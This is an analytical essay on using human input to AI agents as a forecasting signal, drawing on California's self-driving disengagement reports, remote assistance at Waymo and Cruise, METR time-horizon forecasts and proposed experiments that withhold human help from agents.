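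Dividing training labour equally among tasks assigns too much to small ones, since a four-hour programming job draws on more of the training than a quick question about a recipe. If the average task would take a person six minutes, the 240-minute spreadsheet task should get 40 times the average share. That adds about five minutes to the original 71 in the first year and just over one minute in the second. Leaving training labour out of the total makes little difference for widely used models.

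Training labour can add a lot to the human input per task when a skill is rarely used. If a developer spends $10 million teaching a model a skill that people use only 100,000 times, the training costs $100 per use. That would pay for an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour, and the expert may need less than an hour to do the task.

This may become more common if companies train models for their own use. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that every job will need its own agents and that companies should adapt open models to their own work. Foody is Mercor's chief executive and would benefit if they did. Mercor expects foundation model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If companies do adapt their own models, each company's training labour would serve only that company's tasks, unless suppliers could reuse much of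 it for other customers.

### Two explanations for the spending on experts

Rising spending on experts could mean that models still depend on people for each new skill. A model that has learned to program may still need accountants to teach it accounting and lawyers to teach it law. Developers need harder tasks whenever models improve, which supports this reading. willdepue expects a growing need for experts and thinks spending on data could grow more than tenfold by 2030. Foody writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable.

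High spending could also mean that developers are paying people once to automate work that models will then do many times. SemiAnalysis describes copies of websites as a one-time purchase, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. In the case of Katya's old job, a company that pays a few hundred writers for several months can use the results for as long as businesses want marketing copy. On this reading, the spending is an upfront investment and should fall once models have learned most of the valuable skills.

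Both explanations predict that spending will rise now, so the rise isn't evidence for one over the other. Both may be right, for different kinds of work. A copy of a website stays useful until the site changes, while a set of hard legal problems stays useful only until models can solve them. The second explanation has more support for any one skill at a fixed level of difficulty, because models can reuse what they have learned without further human labour. The first better describes the industry as a whole, which keeps moving on to harder tasks and new professions.

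Human labour per new skill would be more informative than total spending. Suppose developers teach models five new skills one year, using 100,000 hours of expert work for each, and 20 the next year, using 50,000 hours for each. Total labour doubles from 500,000 hours to a million, although each skill takes half as much.

To measure this, a developer could choose a profession that its models haven't trained on and set aside a fixed test of its tasks. It would record the model's score before any training, then count the expert hours needed to reach, say, 70%. The developer would repeat this for each new generation of models, using a different but comparable profession each time because experience in the first would carry over. If models started with higher scores and needed fewer hours, they would be getting better at learning new work with little human help. If the hours stayed the same, each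 new skill would still take about as much teaching as before. The developer would also have to keep counting hours after the model reached 70%, in case maintaining the skill took further human work.

Such a measure might give earlier warning than interventions or review time, because training happens before users see the model. Spending on training for a particular field could also give early warning, but there a rise in human input, rather than a fall, would point to more autonomy. For example, when developers start buying large numbers of accounting tasks, that may be the first sign that models will soon do more accounting alone. A forecaster who added training labour to the other forms of human input could miss this sign, because the rise might cancel out a fall in the help that users give.

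## What self-driving cars showed about counting human takeovers

Companies have logged human help to AI agents for only a year or two, which is too short to show whether that help shrinks before agents can work alone. Self-driving cars have a longer public record. For about ten years, California required companies to report how often people took over from the cars they were testing, and some companies now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Takeovers became much rarer before driverless service began, but the rate also changed for reasons unrelated to how well the cars drove. California stopped collecting this data in April 2026.

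### How California counted

A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology detected a failure or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a test car with no driver, it covered cases where safety required turning the technology off. Each year, every company with a testing permit reported its disengagements, their causes, who or what had initiated them, and the autonomous miles each car had driven.

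Seven companies, including Google, Tesla and Nissan, had to file the first reports by 1 January 2016, according to ITS International (2016). The reports left out simulations, private roads and tests in other states. They also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers for rides, as California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

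Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, drove 1,271,587 autonomous miles in California in the year to November 2018. It had 114 disengagements, or 11,154 miles per disengagement.

### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo's main rival for most of this period was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The table shows miles per disengagement for reporting years ending on 30 November.

| Year | Waymo | Cruise |
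|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | 35 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 11,154 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 | 28,520 |

These figures come from the companies' filings, as reported by The Robot Report, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, The Verge (2020), *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives 76 disengagements per million miles as the lowest rate for any company. That rate is almost certainly Waymo's, so Waymo's figure for 2019 is converted from it.

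Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Cruise did so in San Francisco in February 2022. It was the only company giving paid driverless rides there until July 2023, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

Cruise's service ended after a crash on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that the DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors stopped funding the service. Waymo's service continues, and the company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver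 through June 2026.

Both companies' figures improved well before they launched. Waymo passed 11,000 miles per disengagement in the year ending 23 months before its public launch, and Cruise passed 12,000 in the year ending 26 months before its launch. A lead of about two years would be long enough to act on. But two companies are a tiny sample, and the threshold of 11,000 to 12,000 miles is visible only in hindsight. Waymo's figures also describe California, while its launch was in Arizona, and no one could have predicted from these figures that Cruise would stop.

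After 2020, miles per disengagement was a poor measure even of Waymo's own progress. Waymo's disengagements rose from 21 in 2020 to 292 in 2021, or about one every 7,900 miles. Waymo attributed the rise to introducing a new vehicle, according to The Verge (2022). Yet it began driverless operation in San Francisco in 2022. In 2025, it averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement, about a third lower than in 2020, although it was now providing over a million passenger trips a month in California.

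Other companies' figures are just as hard to interpret. According to Consumer Watchdog's summary of the 2025 filings, Amazon's Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement in 2025, three times Waymo's figure. In 2020 Zoox's figure was 1,627. The figure for Nuro, which supplies technology for a robotaxi service planned by Uber, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

Part of the explanation is that the data no longer included Waymo's most successful cars. The company drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but its disengagement report for 2025 covers only 3.3 million. Logs of interactive AI use similarly stop including jobs once they are automated.

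Driverless test cars can also raise the average number of miles per disengagement, because nobody is aboard to take over. Juliussen (2024) points out in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that few disengagements are reported for these cars. Driverless cars accounted for nearly half of all test miles in 2025, so a company could improve its figure just by moving more of its testing to them.

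### Why companies and researchers distrusted the number

Companies had a lot of freedom to decide what to report. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. An article republished by Consumer Watchdog notes that some companies disclosed events nearly identical to ones that others left out. Even the California DMV has described the rule inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only technology failures and takeovers that safety required.

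How often humans take over also depends on the roads. Robohub noted in an earlier article that city streets with pedestrians are much harder than highways, and Sherwood News points out that a company could drive easy miles in California and do its difficult testing elsewhere. Interventions per session can fall in the same way when people give AI agents easier tasks.

More demanding testing can make a company look worse. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that some disengagements came from planned fault injection, in which engineers introduce a fault to see how the car responds. Safety drivers are also typically told to take over if they have any doubt, but the amount of doubt that prompts a takeover varies between drivers and companies.

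*Safety Case Templates* warns that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if its software hasn't changed. Research reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that automatic disengagements became less common as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones remained high. The review interprets this as continued distrust of the technology, but drivers could also have noticed problems the cars didn't detect.

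Small counts make the annual rankings even less reliable. Waymo had 21 disengagements in 2020 and Cruise had 27. If disengagements occurred independently at a constant rate, Waymo's true average could have been from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement, and Cruise's from about 20,000 to 43,000. In 2016 BMW reported a single disengagement in 638 miles, which made it look 18 times better than Cruise.

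Companies had good reason to keep the number of reported takeovers down, since the press used it to rank them every year. They could do this by choosing easy roads, leaving out borderline cases or, dangerously, encouraging safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. This doesn't prove that any company manipulated its figures. But the companies reported their own figures, and Claims Journal (2020) notes that they also questioned the data's value. The number was still the only standardized public measure of the technology in the United States.

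Waymo used a more informative method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). When a safety driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. The paper covers 6.1 million miles and reports both actual contacts with other road users and contacts that occurred only in these simulations. This separates takeovers that prevented a collision from those that were merely cautious, but it depends on the simulation correctly predicting how other road users would have behaved.

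### California's new rules

On 28 April 2026, the DMV abolished disengagement reports because it believed they did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report system failures that make a test driver take over, certain episodes of hard braking during testing, and vehicle immobilizations, along with total miles and crashes.

An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked emergency vehicles. Unlike the old reports, the new ones also cover cars in commercial service, so the most capable cars no longer drop out of the data. But none of the new reports includes how often a remote worker advises a car that then drives on by itself.

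### From the driver's seat to the support centre

A car with no driver inside can still request human help over a mobile connection. California distinguishes between a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time, and a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice while its software continues to drive. An assistant might help a car identify an object or find a way around construction work.

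In November 2023, a month after the crash, Cruise disclosed how much of this help its cars received. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. A spokesperson added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that there was about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

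Assistance was therefore about 6,000 times as frequent as the disengagements Cruise had reported for 2020. Both figures can be accurate, because a request for advice is much less serious than a takeover, and Cruise said that its cars often asked for help before they were certain they needed it. But anyone who used disengagements to estimate the human work in a driverless service would have greatly underestimated it. In 2019, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* used Cruise's 5,205 miles per disengagement to estimate how often cars would call on remote staff. Four years later, Cruise's cars were asking for help roughly a thousand times as often as that.

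The cars still needed little human time. Assistance for 2% to 4% of an hour is 1.2 to 2.4 minutes. Cruise paid for three to four minutes of an assistant's time per car-hour, because each assistant covered 15 to 20 cars and had to be available even when no car needed help. A driver would have spent the full 60 minutes, so using remote assistants instead cut human time by more than 90%, not counting the people who cleaned, charged and recovered the cars.

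Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. They answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo had told Congress its staff had never driven its robotaxis remotely on US roads. US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training.

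The published figures don't show whether Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. Waymo has more than twice as many cars per assistant, but its 3,000 cars include those that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. If they average 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 are on the road at any moment, or 17 per assistant, which is no better than Cruise's ratio in 2023. At 12 miles per hour, the ratio would be 28.

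Minutes of assistant time per ride are easier to compare over time. Having 70 assistants on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. If Waymo published the same figures every year, outsiders could track human input per ride even without knowing how often the assistants step in.

No company has disclosed that frequency since. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for it in February 2026, and all seven refused, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Remote help can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them, and both kinds of intervention add equally to the count.

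Averages also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. A support centre staffed for an ordinary day can't cope with a problem that affects the whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

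### Lessons for measuring AI agents

A company can reduce how often users step in by moving the work to someone else, as robotaxi companies did when they replaced drivers with remote assistants. Suppose an agent stops asking the online shop's developer for approval and sends doubtful actions to a review team at the agent's vendor. The developer's log would record less human input, but the total might not have changed. A useful measure has to count the paid time of everyone who supports the agent, including time spent waiting for requests.

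Agent developers could also copy Waymo's method of replaying takeovers. This should be easier for them because they can often save the state of a software project just before someone intervenes, then let the agent continue without the intervention. If the agent succeeds, the intervention wasn't necessary. Replays would also identify tasks that were wrongly counted as needing help when calculating unaided success rates. Actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or paying a supplier, would still need a simulation.

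California's experience also suggests that companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what counts as an intervention, especially if customers or investors start using the number to compare products. A company could improve its ranking by turning on automatic approval. Independent testing on a fixed set of tasks would make this harder.

Human takeovers are harder to interpret for AI agents than for cars. Driving is one repeated task measured in miles, and even miles varied too much for a fair comparison. An agent may answer a simple question in one session and rebuild a payment system in the next, so the mix of tasks can distort its record far more. A car's bad turn is usually obvious within seconds, while a mistake in code may go unnoticed for months, so a lack of interventions is weaker evidence that an agent did good work.

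Driverless cars also need to be extremely reliable before anyone lets them carry passengers, and California requires a permit. Most agents don't need one, and delegating a long task can save time even if the agent usually fails. People may therefore let agents work alone at intervention rates that would be too high for a driverless car, so the two-year lead seen with Waymo and Cruise is a poor guide to how much warning falling human input would give for agents.

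## How well these trends have forecast so far

For driverless cars, it became clear only in hindsight how long the fall in human takeovers preceded driverless service. For AI agents, forecasters have published dated predictions, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Most of these forecasts extend the trend in time horizon rather than the trend in human help, which has a shorter record. Their track record is best for the trend's own next values, weaker for how much real work agents finish unaided, and weakest for economic effects.

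### Forecasts of the horizon itself

In late 2025, when the longest horizon METR had measured was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll on what the best 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. They also gave about a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable number to report by then.

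Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the growth since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours, half her median. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published between these two forecasts, projected horizons of roughly a day.

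| Source | Date | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff poll | Late 2025 | 29% chance of more than 32 hours |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Epoch AI | February 2026 | About a day |
| Cotra | March 2026 | Over 100 hours |
| Latest measurement | November 2026 | About a working week, or 40 hours |

If 40 hours is right, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her March guess was too high by a factor of 2.5, so revising the forecast after one noisy result made it less accurate. This comparison is provisional because the 40 hours comes from press accounts of METR's update, METR has changed its tasks since January, and newer models may already do better.

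Anyone can repeat the exercise by extending a published doubling time. The extrapolations in the table start from either Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 or Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and run to METR's November update.

| Doubling time | From 5 hours, over 12 months | From 12 hours, over 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the original figure) | 16 hours | 29 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 34 hours | 51 hours |
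| 3.6 months (November update) | 50 hours | 68 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 86 hours | 101 hours |

The 131-day trend comes closest to 40 hours from either starting point. METR had published it in January, so a forecaster could have used it at the time. The 3.6-month trend comes from the same update as the measurement, so it is more a description than a forecast. The right-hand column is the weaker test because its starting estimate is uncertain. Even the 3.6-month trend reaches only 30 hours if it starts from 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's confidence interval for that model.

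Forecasts of a break in the trend have done no better. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that might have led to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 was released that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Another forecast, from early 2026, estimated recent growth at tenfold a year but predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and couldn't keep multiplying it once it used a large share of their computing power. The horizon grew eightfold in a year, from five hours to 40, so the slowdown hasn't clearly begun. But a doubling time fitted to several years of models would barely reflect a slowdown that began this autumn.

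METR's method does not force the growth to look exponential, since its estimates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, do not use models' release dates. METR also found that an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. However, a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early years, so a good record cannot be used to predict when the growth will end.

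The record also covers only work where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up in the same way.

### From the benchmark to the workplace

A benchmark can greatly exaggerate what agents do at work and still be useful for forecasting. If it exaggerates by a constant multiple, real work follows it after a fixed delay:

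delay = log2(ratio) × doubling time

Naam's ratio of 33 between benchmark and internal horizons at OpenAI is about five doublings, which is a delay of 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. His larger ratio of 133 gives a delay of 25 months, so a fourfold error in the ratio moves the date by only seven months.

Operating a computer through its screen seems to fit this pattern. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons for such tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures but have grown at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. At that rate, these tasks are about 32 to 40 months behind writing code.

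If the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real-work horizon grows, so does the delay before agents reach the same horizon on real work. In the earlier rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates, the internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months and reached 2 hours 13 minutes in October. METR's 40-hour horizon is 18 times as long. At five months per doubling, OpenAI's agents would need 21 months to reach 40 hours on real work. If the benchmark horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the delay a year from now would be about 26 months. A forecaster could allow for the growing delay if both rates held.

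At 80% success, the outlook is much worse. The internal horizon in the same calculation rose only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, which means it doubles about every two years. At that pace, closing a 33-fold gap would take ten years. The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones, but a benchmark that doesn't reflect real work at 80% success is a poor guide to when people can stop checking AI output.

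Scenarios that expected growth to speed up missed by more. Naam also checked the original *AI 2027*, a well-known account of how AI might soon become superhuman, and found that its 80% horizons were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Those errors were around three times as large as the benchmark's.

### Expert-level scores and a quiet economy

In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that AI's economic impact remained muted even though GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work products, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Hundreds of experts helped build the benchmark's tasks, and it had looked like a good candidate for predicting economic effects. Like Naam, Epoch AI attributes the mismatch to benchmarks being made of tidy tasks that are easy to score.

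The timing weakens this argument a little. Epoch AI was writing roughly two months after GPT-5.2 came out, and companies take longer than that to reorganise their work. GDPval might still lead the economy by several years, but nobody can use it to predict when the effects will arrive without knowing how long the lead is.

Epoch AI's alternative is to regularly test how far an agent gets on jobs its own staff had done. One writer spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, then forecast when an AI would do them well enough to use.

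| Task | Result in early 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page of a complex economic model | Working page, wrong predictions, missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Inaccurate and stilted after two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

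The article took a lot of human input. The writer gave about forty comments and then decided that starting again from scratch would be easier, so the time spent on comments was extra work. Moving an article between websites takes the writer about two hours and is mostly drudgery, yet the agents did worst at it. With one worker and three tasks, the exercise is more an anecdotal record than a measurement, but its forecasts have dates and anyone at Epoch AI could easily rerun it.

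Even success on all three wouldn't eliminate the job, because the person would move on to whatever the AI still couldn't do. Epoch AI gives the example of its podcast, where if a model wrote better questions than the staff, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Human input on any fixed list of tasks can therefore fall to zero while people stay as busy as before.

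### Crashing waves and rising tides

Human help may fade slowly or disappear suddenly, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls the sudden case a crashing wave, in which models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. It calls the gradual case a rising tide, in which models get somewhat better at all tasks.

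The researchers, at MIT, started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and collected up to two concrete examples of each. Five of 41 models attempted each example. People with experience of the job then scored the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. Scores of 4 to 6 mean that the answer is useful after editing, and 7 or more that it is acceptable as it stands. The July version covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and more than 60,000 ratings. (In the March version, Mertens and colleagues put the number of tasks at more than 11,000.)

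Models scored 7 or more in 60% of cases. Task length made surprisingly little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate down to 53%. In METR's original data, the same increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08, which would take a 60% success rate down to 34%.

The next table shows how the slope affects human input, measured as the share of tasks that fail and so need a person to repair them. It assumes that a model's 50% horizon starts at four hours and grows tenfold in each of the next two years. The steep curve has a slope of 1.5, as in the worked example of a 12-hour model in the section on time horizons, and the flat curve has the MIT slope of 0.27.

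| Task length | Steep: now | Steep: in two years | Flat: now | Flat: in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 18% | 1% | 43% | 31% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 5% | 50% | 37% |
| 40 hours | 82% | 18% | 57% | 43% |
| 400 hours | 95% | 50% | 63% | 50% |

On the steep curve, people nearly stop fixing the AI's work on four-hour tasks within two years, while half of the 400-hour tasks still fail. A job made up of four-hour tasks would be transformed. On the flat curve, the failure rate drops by about 13 percentage points at every task length, and the AI doesn't become reliable enough to leave alone at any of them. Falling human input would give plenty of warning in that case, because it would decline for many years across nearly all jobs before it disappeared from any. On the steep curve the warning is shorter, and an average over all tasks can hide it.

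Success rates rise gradually on METR's curves, though. Going from 10% to 90% success takes 9.7 doublings on the steep curve, or nearly three years at 3.6 months per doubling. On the flat curve it takes 54 doublings, or 12 years even at the MIT study's shorter doubling time of 2.7 months.

That doubling time is shorter than METR's mostly because the slope is flat. When success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, a tiny improvement lets a model match its old success rate on much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. It also gives steadier estimates. Between the March and July versions, the estimated doubling time dropped from 3.8 months to 2.7, while the estimated time for failures to halve changed only from 2.4–3.2 years to 2.2–2.8.

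One paper forecasts success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, but calls this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The best models failed on just under 30% of 1.5-hour tasks in late 2025. Halving that rate twice over five years would bring it to about 7%, which is consistent with the forecast. Nobody can score the forecast yet because the newest models in the data date from the third quarter of 2025.

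It isn't clear why the two slopes differ so much. Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks matters more than the field, since METR's tasks have definite right answers. The MIT slope is only 0.29 even for computer and mathematical jobs, so METR's focus on software doesn't fully explain the gap. Inaccurate estimates of task length could also flatten the curve, but the researchers calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.

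The test's format may also have made the curve look flatter than it is. Every example had to fit into one self-contained prompt, with no files to edit and nobody to consult, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. These limits may have removed much of what made a week-long task take a week. The raters also read the answers instead of using them, and mistakes in long, complicated work are probably harder to spot by reading. The steeper curve therefore seems the safer assumption for an agent working in a real codebase.

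One result agrees with the data from inside AI companies. The longest tasks the models could handle at 80% success never exceeded about five minutes, compared with roughly 12 to 16 minutes in the estimates for OpenAI.

### When people do the last tenth

A low average can also mislead. Suppose people do 10% of the work on a project and nobody can speed that part up. Even if agents do the rest instantly, the project finishes at most ten times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

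overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the share of the original working time that still needs people, and s is how much faster agents do the rest.

| Share left to people | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Agents instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

A fall in the human share from 60% to 50% raises the limit from 1.7 to 2. A fall from 10% to 1% looks slightly smaller on a chart of human input but raises the limit from 10 to 100. Most of the economic effect could therefore come at the end of the decline, when the chart looks almost flat. A logarithmic scale is better for forecasting because it gives each halving of human input the same space.

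The law applies to how fast a single project can finish. A company can still run more projects at once by hiring more people, or by having each person give a tenth of their time to each of ten projects. It can also cut the human part of a project by dropping an approval step, at some risk.

### What happens when the people leave

Hours are a poor measure of how much the work depends on people. Agents may need a researcher to choose their experiments, even if that takes only one hour a week. But if a reviewer spends ten hours reading code that is already correct, removing the reviewer wouldn't make the code any worse.

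Cotra's test for full automation avoids this problem by asking how far productivity drops when the people go. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and places it on a scale with three named points:

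- Adequacy: without people, machines still make some progress, however slow.
- Parity: removing the machines would hurt more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

Her example is farming. Tractors and harvesters account for most of what a modern farm produces, but they would stand idle without people, so farming hasn't reached even adequacy. The output lost by removing people and the output lost by removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive.

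Cotra thought AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there yet, and that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. A March post in Planned Obsolescence gave a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026. Full automation by then now looks very unlikely, since agents at OpenAI were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October, but a miss would be consistent with a 10% forecast.

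She also notes that adequacy could pass unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to agents that could only just manage it. A deliberate experiment could find out. A company would take the tasks its staff are about to delegate and assign each at random to ordinary working conditions or to a group in which nobody may help after the initial brief. Reviewers who don't know which group a result came from would then judge all the finished work. The loss from withholding help is:

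loss = 1 − (success rate without help ÷ success rate with help)

Existing logs only loosely constrain how much agents' success rate would fall without human help. By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI's agents succeed on about 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks overall and on 35% with no intervention. Withholding help would halve the success rate if every intervention was essential, but would not change it if the agents would always have recovered by themselves. Only random assignment can show where the true relative loss lies between 0% and 50%.

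If a company assigns 100 tasks to each group, and 70 succeed with help and 50 without, the loss is 29%. With so few tasks, though, the plausible range is about 10% to 43%, so the company would need many more to compare itself with a threshold like Cotra's. It would also have to measure how long people spend writing briefs, because those who know they can't step in later will write longer ones. Risky actions, such as changing a live payment system, should be tested on a protected copy or left out of the experiment.

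Withholding help on single tasks also measures little of what people contribute to a research programme. They choose the next task, settle conflicts between projects and notice when the whole plan has gone wrong. To measure that contribution, a company would have to leave agents alone with entire projects for several weeks. There would be far fewer projects than tasks, so the estimate would be rough, but it would come much closer to answering Cotra's question.

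The nearest existing design is a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

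METR's pilot varied the model rather than withholding human help, and it held the task and the quality of the result fixed, which usage logs can't do. Human time fell by 45%. METR counted only active human time, so the saving doesn't depend on how long the agents ran. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured goal, and the saving could be much smaller on work that needs judgment. Researchers could repeat the pilot with each new model, and also run agents with the same brief and no further help. They could then check directly whether the human time needed for a fixed result starts to fall before agents reach more of that result alone.
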